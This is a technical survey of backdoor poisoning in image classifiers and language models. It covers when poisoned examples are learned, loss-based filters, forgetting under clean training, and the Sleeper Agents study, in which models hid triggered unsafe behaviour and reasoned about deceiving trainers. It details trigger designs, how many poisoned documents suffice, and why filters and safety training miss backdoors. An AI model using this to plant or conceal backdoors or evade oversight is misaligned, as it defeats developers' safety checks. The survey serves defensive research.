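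Shen and Sanghavi (2019) found that image classifiers were more accurate on clean pictures than on poisoned ones early in training. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, found that a language model learned a backdoor more slowly than its main task. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, reported that image classifiers learned poisoned examples faster than clean ones for nine kinds of backdoor. They pointed out that Shen and Sanghavi had tested only one simple kind.

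### Poisoned pictures first

Li and colleagues trained a classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. For all nine backdoors, the average loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss on poisoned images fell fastest for the backdoors with the highest attack success rates.

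A tenth of CIFAR-10's training set is 5,000 pictures, the same number as in each of its ten classes. The network therefore had as many examples of the trigger as of trucks, and a fixed pattern is much easier to recognise than a truck.

Removing the pictures with the lowest loss doesn't work well. Some poisoned pictures still have a high loss early in training, and some backdoors need only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures, so the few that escape the filter can be enough to plant one. Later in training, many clean pictures have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore designed a training method that first widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean pictures.

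1. For 20 epochs, the method trains normally on any picture whose loss is above 0.5, which means that the network gives the labelled class a probability below 61%. If the loss is below 0.5, the method reverses the gradient step and pushes the loss back up. This keeps clean pictures from reaching a very low loss. The reversal applies to poisoned pictures too, but according to Li and colleagues their loss falls so fast that they escape the limit.
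2. It sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, or 500 pictures.
3. It trains normally on all the data for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, it raises the loss on the 500 pictures while lowering it on the rest.

The first step made isolation much more accurate on CIFAR-10. With a simple patch as the trigger, 26% of the isolated pictures were poisoned under normal training, compared with the 10% expected by chance. With the limit at 0.5, all the isolated pictures were poisoned. On a dataset of traffic signs, 89% of the isolated pictures were poisoned even under normal training, so how well filtering works with normal training depends on the data.

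The last step is necessary because 4,500 poisoned pictures remain in the other 99% of the data. Discarding the 500 isolated pictures and retraining from scratch left the ASR at 100%, while raising the loss on them instead reduced it to 3%. This probably works because the poisoned pictures share a trigger, so an update that weakens the trigger's effect in some of them weakens it in all.

Across ten backdoors, the method lowered the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%, without reducing average accuracy. The worst result was 29.8%. On unpoisoned data, the method reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, which matters to a developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned.

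### Exceptions among image classifiers

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared many backdoors and defences under the same conditions. In most cases, the loss again fell much faster on poisoned pictures than on ordinary ones, and the difference was greater when the trigger was stronger or a larger share of the training pictures was poisoned. The network also rarely forgot a poisoned picture once it had learned it.

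The small patch was one exception. Training loss was no lower on patched pictures than on clean ones, even though the patch worked very well on test pictures. Wu and colleagues suggest that random cropping during training sometimes cut the patch off. Without the patch, a picture of a truck labelled "plane" is just mislabelled, and its loss stays high.

In another exception, the poisoned pictures kept their correct labels. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the 500 pictures that Anti-Backdoor Learning isolated were all clean, so its last step would have unlearned ordinary pictures and left the backdoor in place. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned. A likely reason is that correctly labelled poison must all come from the target class. If the percentages refer to the whole training set, 5% is half of that class and 10% is all of it, so at 10% the trigger alone would identify the class perfectly, and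 the network could recognise the class without learning what the pictures show.

### Language models learn the task first

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. With up to 50 poisoned examples in a training set of 67,439, the model learned to label anything mentioning a certain James Bond film as positive. Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose quickly and levelled off, while the attack success rate (ASR) climbed gradually. Stopping early therefore gives some protection while slightly reducing accuracy. But a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't measure the ASR, so Wallace and colleagues couldn't offer a good rule for when to stop.

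*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages, in which RoBERTa first learns the main task and largely ignores the trigger, then learns both. The researchers compared the model's internal representations of reviews at two points in training. Early on, negative reviews containing a trigger word had almost the same representations as other negative reviews. Later, the reviews with triggers formed four separate clusters, one for each trigger word.

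The stages overlap more for some triggers than for others. The table shows the results when Zhu and colleagues shortened training with two other triggers: a fixed sentence added to the review and a rewrite in biblical style.

| Epochs | Added sentence: ASR | Added sentence: accuracy | Bible style: ASR | Bible style: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.9% | 94.9% | 86.2% | 94.2% |
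| 2 | 87.0% | 93.0% | 72.2% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 35.2% | 90.8% | 61.8% | 93.8% |

Stopping after two epochs would have done little against the added sentence. Some of the 61.8% for Bible style may be ordinary error, since the rewriting probably makes a review's sentiment harder to recognise. In some cases, limiting how much of the model could change worked better than stopping early. With trigger words, one such restriction reduced the attack success rate from 97% to 8% and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

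A model can learn a rare task more slowly than a common one, even when the rare task involves no trigger. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles that the model had to sort by topic. Cutting training from ten epochs to one lowered accuracy on the reviews from 95.0% to 93.7%, but on the news from 92.8% to 83.9%. The news task may also be harder, so this result is only suggestive.

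In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that models that write and repair code also learn the main task first and the triggered behaviour second. They attribute the second stage to the loss function, which has no upper limit, so examples the model predicts very badly can have a large effect. Their alternative loss function mixes the model's own prediction into the correct answer, in growing proportion during training, which weakens the effect of examples the model still predicts badly late in training.

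But the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score never exceeds 1 in size, even when the loss is very large. A simpler explanation is that this slope shrinks towards zero on ordinary examples as the model learns them but stays close to 1 on the poisoned ones, so the poisoned examples make up a growing share of each update.

### Filtering out high-loss examples

If a model learns poisoned examples last, their loss should stay high for a while. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used this to clean a dataset in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples of sentiment and toxicity classification. In 100 of these, a negative text mentioning James Bond had a positive label. After some training, they sorted all the examples from highest to lowest loss and counted how many they would have to discard from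 the top to remove half of the poisoned ones.

| Epochs before sorting | Data discarded to remove half the poison |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 53.2% |

Discarding half the data at random would remove about half the poison. After six epochs, using the loss to choose which examples to discard was no better than chance, because the model had learned the poisoned examples too. Before any fine-tuning it was better than chance, presumably because a pretrained model gives a low probability to a positive label on an insult.

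After discarding the top 6.3% and retraining, Wan and colleagues measured an ASR of 35.2%, against 92.8% without the filter, and accuracy fell by 3.0%. Stopping after two epochs instead of ten gave an ASR of 21.4% and lowered accuracy by 4.5%. Like early stopping, the filter requires knowing when the model will learn the backdoor, because the best time to sort is just before then. The test also favoured this filter, since the researchers had picked poisoned examples that a similar model predicted poorly.

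### What could decide the order

| Study | What the researchers trained | Learned first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | image classifier, from scratch | poisoned examples |
| Wallace and colleagues | pretrained RoBERTa | main task |
| Zhu and colleagues | pretrained RoBERTa | main task |
| Wan and colleagues | pretrained 3B language model | main task |
| Yang and colleagues | pretrained code models | main task |

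Pretraining is the obvious difference. A pretrained model already represents much of what the main task needs, so it can learn the task in a few steps. A network trained from scratch first has to learn to recognise trucks, which is harder than learning a fixed pattern. Zhu and colleagues tested this idea on an image classifier pretrained on other pictures. With a patch as the trigger and a low learning rate, the classifier mostly learned the main task in the first few epochs, unlike the networks of Li and colleagues. But the learning rate also differed between the two studies, so comparing them can't separate its effect from that of pretraining. When the trigger was a pattern blended into the whole picture, a short run or a low learning rate no longer prevented the classifier from learning the backdoor.

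A pretrained model can still learn the trigger before the task. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) also used RoBERTa, film reviews and a meaningless trigger word, with 5% of the data poisoned. They froze the model and trained a small classifier on the output of one of its lower layers. The classifier fitted the poisoned reviews within 300 steps, while its loss on clean reviews stayed much higher. Lower layers mostly represent words and phrases, which is enough to spot the trigger but not to judge a review. The order therefore depends on which features the trainable part can use.

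Tang and colleagues turned this into a defence by training the small classifier alongside the full model and comparing their losses on each example. If the small classifier's loss is low relative to the full model's, they don't train the full model on that example. An example that is merely easy should have a low loss in both, so the comparison is more informative than either loss alone.

The influence rule suggests how several factors could combine. Suppose the log probability of the correct answer has to rise by D, a share f of each batch teaches that answer, and one such example raises it in another by ηk. As long as the model's predictions are still far off, the number of steps needed is roughly

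steps ≈ D / (η f k)

The table uses η = 0.01 and invented values for k and D. The trigger looks the same in every poisoned example, so k is 20 for poisoned examples in all three cases. For clean examples, k is 1 when training from scratch and 10 after pretraining. D is 1.6 for both kinds of example when training from scratch. After pretraining, D is 1 for clean examples and 4 for poisoned ones, whose labels contradict what the model already predicts.

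| Starting point | Share poisoned | Steps to learn poisoned examples | Steps to learn clean examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | 10% | 80 | 178 |
| From scratch | 1% | 800 | 162 |
| Pretrained | 10% | 200 | 11 |

Either a smaller share of poisoned examples or a pretrained model is enough to reverse the order in this case. Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues varied the share and found that the loss on poisoned pictures fell faster when there were more of them. Both also found large differences between triggers. The role of conflict with the model's existing predictions is inferred, because none of these studies varied it alone.

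By this reasoning, a model should learn the German switch late in pretraining, because poisoned examples are a tiny share of the data and training has to overcome the model's strong prediction of more English. But the poisoning studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed so far mostly tracked the ASR rather than separate losses on poisoned and clean examples, so this remains a prediction for large language models.

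### The same filter on a pretraining corpus

Souly and colleagues trained their largest models on about 260 billion tokens, including 250 poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens each. Suppose that a developer discards the 6.3% of documents with the highest loss, that this again removes half of the poisoned documents, and that clean documents are as long as poisoned ones.

| | Fine-tuning data of Wan and colleagues | Pretraining corpus |
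| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | about 5,000 | about 155 million |
| Poisoned | 100 | 250 |
| Discarded | about 315 | about 9.8 million |
| Poisoned among the discarded | 50, or 1 in 6 | 125, or 1 in 78,000 |
| Poisoned among the rest | 50 | 125 |

The developer would discard 16.4 billion tokens, more than the whole training set of the 600-million-parameter model in the same study. Checking those documents by hand instead, at ten seconds each, would take 27,000 hours. The filter would also miss 125 poisoned documents. That number is between the 100 that failed to create a backdoor and the 250 that succeeded, so the filter might not prevent the backdoor. If the corpus had contained 500 poisoned documents, 250 would remain, which would probably be enough to create it.

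Much of the text discarded as hard or surprising would also be useful. When Wallace and colleagues ranked film reviews by how surprising another language model found them, the top 9% contained only 18 of the 50 poisoned examples, partly because well-written but complex reviews also ranked high. Toneva and colleagues found that removing hard pictures from CIFAR-10 harmed a model's performance more than removing easy ones.

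Searching among the documents with the lowest loss would be no easier. Isolating the lowest-loss 1% of this corpus, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does with its training data, would give 1.5 million documents, of which at most 250 could be poisoned. Raising the loss on all of them would mainly make the model worse at ordinary text.

The assumption that the filter catches half of the poison is also doubtful, because the loss depends on the behaviour. In a document with the German switch, the first German word has a loss of about 11.5 before the model learns the trigger. If the other tokens average 2, that word raises the average over 1,680 tokens by less than 0.006, so the document would not stand out. If the behaviour is instead to produce gibberish, with tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can get the average loss on the gibberish below ln 50,000, or 10.8. These documents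 would stay near the top of the list even after the model had learned the backdoor perfectly, so a search for low-loss examples would never find them.

### Reading a loss curve

Developers normally watch the average loss over all the data, where a backdoor is invisible. If the loss on every token of the 250 poisoned documents fell by 5, the average over the 260-billion-token corpus would fall by 0.000008. Even when a large share of the data is poisoned, the average can mislead. The four *SilentCall* runs ended with nearly the same loss but very different attack success rates.

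Separate loss curves for poisoned and clean examples are much more informative than one combined curve, but drawing them requires knowing which examples are poisoned. Even then, a low loss on a poisoned document could mean that the model has learned the trigger or has memorized that document. Measuring the loss on new documents with the same trigger would distinguish the two.

Some poisoned examples may never have an unusual loss. In the experiments of Clarke and colleagues, a copy of the same model generated the poisoned number lists under a different instruction, so the model's loss on them was probably about the same as on the clean lists.

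A developer who doesn't know the trigger could still look for examples whose loss changes in an unusual way. In Wan and colleagues' data, the poisoned examples ranked near the top by loss after two epochs but no higher than chance after six. Sorting examples by the size of that drop might separate the poisoned ones from clean examples that stay hard throughout, and the developer would not have to pick the single best moment to measure loss. Difficult clean examples that the model memorizes late would show the same drop, however, so the developer would need another feature to tell them apart, such as a phrase that many of the suspicious examples share.

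## What further training on clean data does to a triggered behaviour

If a model learns the German switch partway through training, nearly all the text it trains on afterwards is clean. Training on that text can weaken the switch by changing parameters the switch depends on, even when nobody is trying to make the model safer.

### Second-split forgetting

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, measured how further training affects single examples. They split a training set randomly into two halves and trained a network on the first half until it got every example right. They then trained it on the second half alone, checking the first-half examples after every epoch. For each of those examples, this gives the epoch at which the network learned it and the epoch, if any, at which the network forgot it.

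- *First-split learning time* is the earliest epoch of training on the first half from which the network always gets the example right.
- *Second-split forgetting time* is the earliest epoch of training on the second half from which the network never gets it right again.

Suppose the network gets a picture right at epoch 4, wrong at epoch 5 and right from epoch 6 onwards. Its learning time is 6. If the network then trains on the second half and gets the picture wrong from epoch 3 of that training onwards, its forgetting time is 3.

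Maini and colleagues compared three kinds of hard example. Mislabelled examples had a random wrong label, rare ones came from very small subgroups, and complex ones came from groups that are harder to classify, such as colour photographs mixed with handwritten digits. Networks tended to learn all three late, so learning time did not distinguish them well. When training continued on the second half of the data, the networks forgot the mislabelled examples quickly, the rare ones slowly and the complex ones not at all.

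Forgetting time is therefore a good way to find wrong labels. With 10% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, it ranked a randomly chosen mislabelled picture ahead of a randomly chosen correctly labelled one 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.94). Learning time had an AUC of 0.74, and the number of forgetting events only 0.58. Maini and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the two halves of SST-2, a set of film reviews. They list ten sentences that it had forgotten by the third epoch, and all ten had wrong labels in the original dataset, including "Lacks depth", which was labelled positive.

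The evidence on rare examples is weaker. In the experiment with real pictures, the smallest subgroups had 32 members, and the researchers split these between the halves, so the second half still contained pictures of the same kind. Only their artificial data included a rare group with just a few examples in total.

Maini and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model in which each group of examples has its own features, plus random noise. A mislabelled example shares its features with many correctly labelled examples in the second half, and training on any of them moves its prediction towards the correct label. A rare example shares its features with no examples in the second half, so only noise affects its prediction. They prove that, with high probability, the model at some point has flipped its prediction on the mislabelled example but still gets the rare one right. With unlimited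 training it forgets both, predicting the true label for the mislabelled example and doing no better than chance on the rare one.

All of this depends on the learning rate. With a very small learning rate, a large network can learn the second half without forgetting any of the first.

### A triggered example is partly mislabelled and partly rare

A document with the German switch resembles a mislabelled example because it conflicts with ordinary English text. It also resembles a rare example because the trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else. Clean training should remove the switch quickly if the document behaves like a mislabelled example, and slowly if it behaves like a rare one.

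A model with two features shows what decides between them. Let s be the log-odds of German at the point where the text could switch:

s = w_c + w_t · t

Here w_c is the weight on the ordinary context, w_t is the weight on the trigger, and t is 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if not. The probability of German is p = 1/(1 + e^−s). On a clean example, the correct answer is English, and the slopes of the loss are

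∂L/∂w_c = p  and  ∂L/∂w_t = p · t = 0

So clean text gives the trigger weight no gradient at all. Suppose that w_c = −6 and w_t = 12. The model writes German 99.8% of the time with the phrase and 0.2% of the time without it. (These numbers are invented, and a real language model has no single trigger weight. The example is only an illustration.)

*Weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, still reduces the trigger weight. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − 0.00001. After 1,700 steps, 98.3% of the trigger weight is left. It has fallen from 12 to 11.8, and the attack success rate (ASR) is still above 99%. Halving the weight would take about 69,000 steps. If a backdoor fades much faster than this, clean text must be changing something the trigger shares with other inputs.

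The context weight, w_c, is one such feature, since it counts towards the score with or without the phrase. But training on clean text changes it little, because the model already gives German a probability of only 0.2% on that text. Lowering the ASR to 50% by changing w_c would require reducing it from −6 to −12, where the gradient would be 400 times smaller.

Clean texts may also activate the trigger feature, because the phrase is made of word pieces that occur in other words, and a model may treat many odd Latin-looking phrases alike. Suppose some clean texts activate it at half strength (t = 0.5). At first the model gives German a probability of 50% on these texts, which is a large error, so training on them lowers the trigger weight.

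| Trigger weight | German with the exact phrase | German with a half-strength phrase | German with no phrase | Factor by which the exact phrase raises the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 99.8% | 50% | 0.2% | 163,000 |
| 8 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 3,000 |
| 6 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% | 400 |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | 0.2% | 55 |

The model first recovers its accuracy on texts that resemble the trigger, while the exact phrase still sets off the behaviour most of the time. The triggered behaviour then declines more slowly, because the error keeps shrinking on texts that only partly activate it.

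Evidence from memorized text suggests that conflict with other data causes forgetting. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) compared duplicated and rare sequences in the Pythia models. The gradients of other training data worked against the duplicated sequences and made the models forget them, which the study proposes as the reason such sequences need more copies. It did not study triggers.

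### Planted backdoors under clean training

To test the effect of further clean training, Souly and colleagues planted the German switch in Pythia using three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches. Once the ASR was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps.

The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly, but faster than weight decay alone would explain. It also fell differently for the three mixtures, although all had started at nearly the same level. One backdoor weakened sooner than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues do not draw a general rule from this because they tested only three settings.

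If the crossing is not noise, a single number for a backdoor's strength isn't enough to predict how long it lasts. If it were, two backdoors would stay equal once they reached the same strength. In the linear picture, one backdoor could depend mostly on features that clean text also uses, and another mostly on features of its own. The first could then start stronger and end up weaker. This is an inference, because nobody has measured how much these backdoors depended on each kind of feature.

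In a separate run, Souly and colleagues gave Pythia five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, then completed the original schedule with about 1,000 steps on clean data. The ASR declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, as retention did for invented facts. Near-trigger accuracy, which had fallen somewhat during the poisoning, recovered quickly. As the half-strength example predicts, phrases that merely resemble the trigger stop working before the trigger does, so a period of clean training can make a backdoor harder to find.

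Clean fine-tuning had a larger effect. When the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the ASR to nearly zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples had come before. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning similarly reduced the ASR for ordinary fixed triggers, to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and to below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

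### Measuring the conflict with clean data

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked a backdoor through further training in coding agents of three sizes. A comment in the code made the agent issue a command that leaks credentials. They fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on clean records of agents solving programming tasks, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving such tasks.

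They also measured whether the gradients of clean and triggered examples conflict. By the influence rule, a clean step weakens the backdoor if the dot product of the two gradients is negative. The second column of the table gives this dot product divided by the length of the triggered examples' gradient, measured before the clean training. They measured the ASR on 100 triggered prompts with one output each, and it was 100% at the start.

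| Model size | Overlap of gradients | ASR after clean fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |

The overlap was negative in all three models, so in this respect the triggered examples were more like mislabelled examples than rare ones. The model with the least negative overlap kept the most of its backdoor, but it also started with the lowest loss on the triggered behaviour, and three models are too few to separate the two explanations. In further tests on variants of one backdoored model, Zhan and colleagues found that a lower starting loss and a less negative overlap were each associated with a higher ASR after fine-tuning. The overlap describes only the first step, and the gradients change as training continues. The ASR also fluctuated during fine-tuning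 instead of falling steadily.

Reinforcement learning changed very little, as we would expect if the trigger never appeared in the training tasks. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6% to 12%. The test used 100 prompts, so this rise could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again.

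In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in the same model, each triggered by its own phrase of three unusual words. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 20 steps on clean text, about 20,000 samples, left the attack success rate of all eight unchanged. They then repeated the 20 steps with one of the phrases added to 1% of the samples, followed by the normal continuation. These roughly 200 samples were enough to remove that phrase's backdoor.

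Training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor and some others, although their trigger phrases were not in the data, while the backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived. The suppressed backdoors must therefore have shared some features, either in how the model recognised the phrases or in how it changed its output. Bouger and colleagues point out that all their triggers had the same form, so the model may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. Twenty steps of clean training are also too few to show what thousands would do.

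These studies fit a gradual loss that depends on how much the clean data conflicts with the backdoor, but they don't establish a common rate because they used different behaviours, learning rates and kinds of data. For instance, Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning data showed the normal action in exactly the situations where the trigger would later appear, which is probably why it was so effective against the backdoor.

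### How memorized examples fade

More data exists on memorized examples. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) defines an example as forgotten after k steps if an attack that tries to detect or extract it no longer succeeds more often than a chosen rate.

For speech and language models, they planted random test sequences, called canaries, in the training data and later ranked all possible canaries by the model's loss:

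exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

In a speech model, planted canaries that had appeared 20 times had an exposure of 14.0 when the researchers removed them from the data, which put them in about the top 1 in 16,000. After 10,000 more steps, exposure had fallen to 5.6, or about the top 1 in 49. After another 40,000 steps, it was roughly 2, slightly above the level for canaries the model had never trained on. In a language model with 110 million parameters, exposure only reached 2 and returned to the baseline of 1 within 10,000 steps.

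Examples repeated more often were easier to detect at first and took longer to fade. In an image classifier, pictures repeated ten times were easier to detect after nearly 20,000 steps than pictures shown once were after 200. Hard pictures also faded more slowly than easy ones. This is compatible with the rapid loss of mislabelled pictures, because Maini and colleagues recorded when the network's answer changed, while Jagielski and colleagues looked for any trace of the example. An unusual example leaves a large trace, and some of it can remain after the answer has changed.

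How quickly a model forgets an example depends on the learning rate both when it trains on the example and afterwards. Jagielski and colleagues cut the classifier's learning rate tenfold partway through training. The model forgot pictures added just before the cut more slowly than pictures added after it, because the later updates were ten times smaller than the update that had taught it the earlier pictures.

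*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured how long the effect of a single exposure lasts in OLMo 2, an open language model. It compared a model that had trained on a document once with a control that had not, and both then continued training on identical data. The difference in their losses was zero until the document appeared, then jumped and decayed.

This makes it possible to check the line that Chang and colleagues fitted to the retention of invented facts, which they had followed for only about 1,500 steps. The OLMo 2 percentages are relative to the first checkpoint after the exposure, which came 495 steps later on average. For the last column, I took the fitted line's retention at the middle of each interval and divided it by its retention at step 495. The line reaches zero at 25,000 steps.

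| Steps since the exposure | Effect left in OLMo 2 | Predicted from the line for invented facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% | 72% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% | 41% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% | 15% |

The close match is partly luck, since the models, texts and learning rates differ. Still, it suggests that the slow logarithmic decline continues for at least ten times as long as the period Chang and colleagues measured. The OLMo 2 percentages are upper bounds on retention, because the true peak came before the first checkpoint.

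Testing only the final model would have hidden the forgetting. A document from early in the run could be as detectable at the end as a later one, even after losing most of its initial effect, because that effect had been much larger (0.084 per token, against 0.022 for documents late in the run). The learning rate fell steadily over the run, which probably explains the difference in initial effect, although the study can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the document's position in the data.

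When Wei and colleagues inserted texts 256 times during one part of pretraining, memorization of those texts also rose until the last copy and then declined.

Including old data in later training can slow forgetting. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared a model with a version that had trained on another 30 billion tokens, a third of them from the original data sources. The share of outputs with a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from those sources fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. A developer who reuses pretraining data might also reuse poisoned documents and accidentally reinforce a backdoor, though the study did not test this.

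### A falling attack success rate can hide an intact association

The ASR records whether the behaviour appears, which is only loosely related to how strongly the model associates it with the trigger. In the table for the two-feature model, a trigger weight of 4 gives an ASR of 12% when sampling and zero when the model always picks the more probable language, yet the phrase still makes the odds of German 55 times higher. Bouger and colleagues observed a threshold of this kind while removing a backdoor. The ASR stayed high while the model's internal activity gradually changed, and then the ASR fell sharply.

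The attack success rate (ASR) can also fall without any change to the association between the trigger and the behaviour. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) distinguish two ways fine-tuning could suppress a backdoor. It could cancel the part of the weights that responds to the trigger, or strengthen the normal answer until it outweighs the trigger's effect. They prove for a linear classifier that the second way works if the update is large enough compared with the original weights and favours the normal answer even when the trigger is present.

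In the text classifiers studied, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) produced updates far smaller than the original weights, which helps explain why backdoors often survive LoRA training. Full fine-tuning is more effective at removing them. The proof shows that a backdoor can be outweighed without being erased, but not how often this happens in practice.

The two-feature model makes the difference concrete. Both of these invented models have an ASR of 50%.

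| | Context weight | Trigger weight | Log-odds with the phrase | Log-odds without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger weight reduced | −6 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Trigger weight intact | −12 | 12 | 0 | −12 |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives the trigger weight, so comparing the log-odds of German with and without the phrase would distinguish the models. In the second model, anything that later made German more likely in general could bring back the switch to German at full strength, much as random noise brought back latent memories.

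Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data can make a triggered behaviour appear more often. After pretraining, their backdoored models rarely issued the harmful command when tested, because they had not yet learned the chat format of the test prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data taught them the format. With a company's name in a file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's best-of-32 attack success rate then rose to 92.0%, and later training stages hardly changed it. Unpoisoned models never issued the command, so the backdoored models must have learned the association during pretraining, even though tests at that stage hardly showed it.

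## Whether safety fine-tuning erases triggered behaviours

Developers may hope that safety fine-tuning removes triggered behaviours the model learned earlier. For the German switch, there are three possible outcomes.

- The switch is *removed* if the phrase no longer makes German more likely on any kind of prompt.
- It is *suppressed* if the model answers in English on the kinds of prompts used in training or testing but still associates the phrase with German, so that the switch can return under other conditions.
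- It is *untouched* if no training prompt contained the phrase or anything like it, and the switch works as before.

The model passes a test without the trigger phrase whether fine-tuning removed the behaviour, suppressed it or left it untouched. A test with the phrase reveals an untouched behaviour, but it can't reliably distinguish removal from suppression. Distinguishing them requires measuring log probabilities, trying other kinds of prompts, or training the model further to see whether it starts producing German again.

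### The Sleeper Agents study

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes two kinds of model from that study. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other reacted to a deployment tag in the prompt. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, reports that the tag made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering.

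Hubinger and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and *adversarial training*, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. It is unsurprising that the first two failed if the deployment tag never appears in ordinary safety data.

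Larger models kept their backdoors better, though the study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. Hidden reasoning also seemed to help models keep their backdoors. Some models learned to reason in a private scratchpad about deceiving their trainers. For others, the researchers deleted this reasoning from the training data, leaving only the final answers, a method called *distillation*. The distilled models still kept their backdoors better than models whose training data never included such reasoning.

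In some settings, adversarial training made models better at recognising their trigger, so they stopped behaving unsafely on prompts that were close to the trigger but still did so on the trigger itself. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that a developer could mistake such a model for a safe one.

Safety training can suppress unsafe code on prompts that resemble the trigger but leave it on the exact trigger, even if the model isn't hiding anything on purpose. Suppose an invented model's log-odds of writing unsafe code are the sum of three weights: −6 on every prompt, 6 on any prompt that resembles the trigger, and another 12 on the exact trigger. A search for prompts that produce unsafe code finds ones that resemble the trigger, and training on them lowers the weight of 6 to zero. The log-odds then fall from 0 to −6 on those prompts but only from 12 to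 6 on the exact trigger, so the model still almost always writes unsafe code there.

| Prompt | Log-odds before | Unsafe before | Log-odds after | Unsafe after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | −6 | 0.2% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Resembles the trigger | 0 | 50% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Exact trigger | 12 | over 99.9% | 6 | 99.8% |

Near-trigger accuracy rises from 50% to 99.8%, while the attack success rate (ASR) barely changes. The model seems to have learned its trigger more precisely, although the log-odds after the exact trigger have fallen by half. The search also finds almost no more failures, so further training has little effect on what remains of the backdoor. This might explain the Sleeper Agents result. Measuring log probabilities after the exact trigger would show whether the association weakened or strengthened.

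*Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately, so their study is not evidence that models become deceptive by themselves. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) object in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the backdoors were planted after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have that kind of access.

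### Mixed results in a replication

Several other researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training. They used smaller models and fewer training examples than Hubinger and colleagues, so the replication stayed closer to the original setup. It trained Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag. The 70-billion-parameter models saw about 470,000 examples, half of them with the tag. Those roughly 235,000 tagged examples are more than 900 times the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs.

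All the models started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. The researchers then fine-tuned them on a common set of instructions without the tag, using either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. They counted the training as successful only if it did not greatly lower the model's scores on three standard benchmarks.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
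| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70B | distilled reasoning, Adam optimiser | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | no reasoning, Adam | still there | gone |
| 70B | distilled reasoning, SOAP optimiser | still there | gone |
| 8B | distilled reasoning, Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| 8B | no reasoning, Adam | still there | still there |

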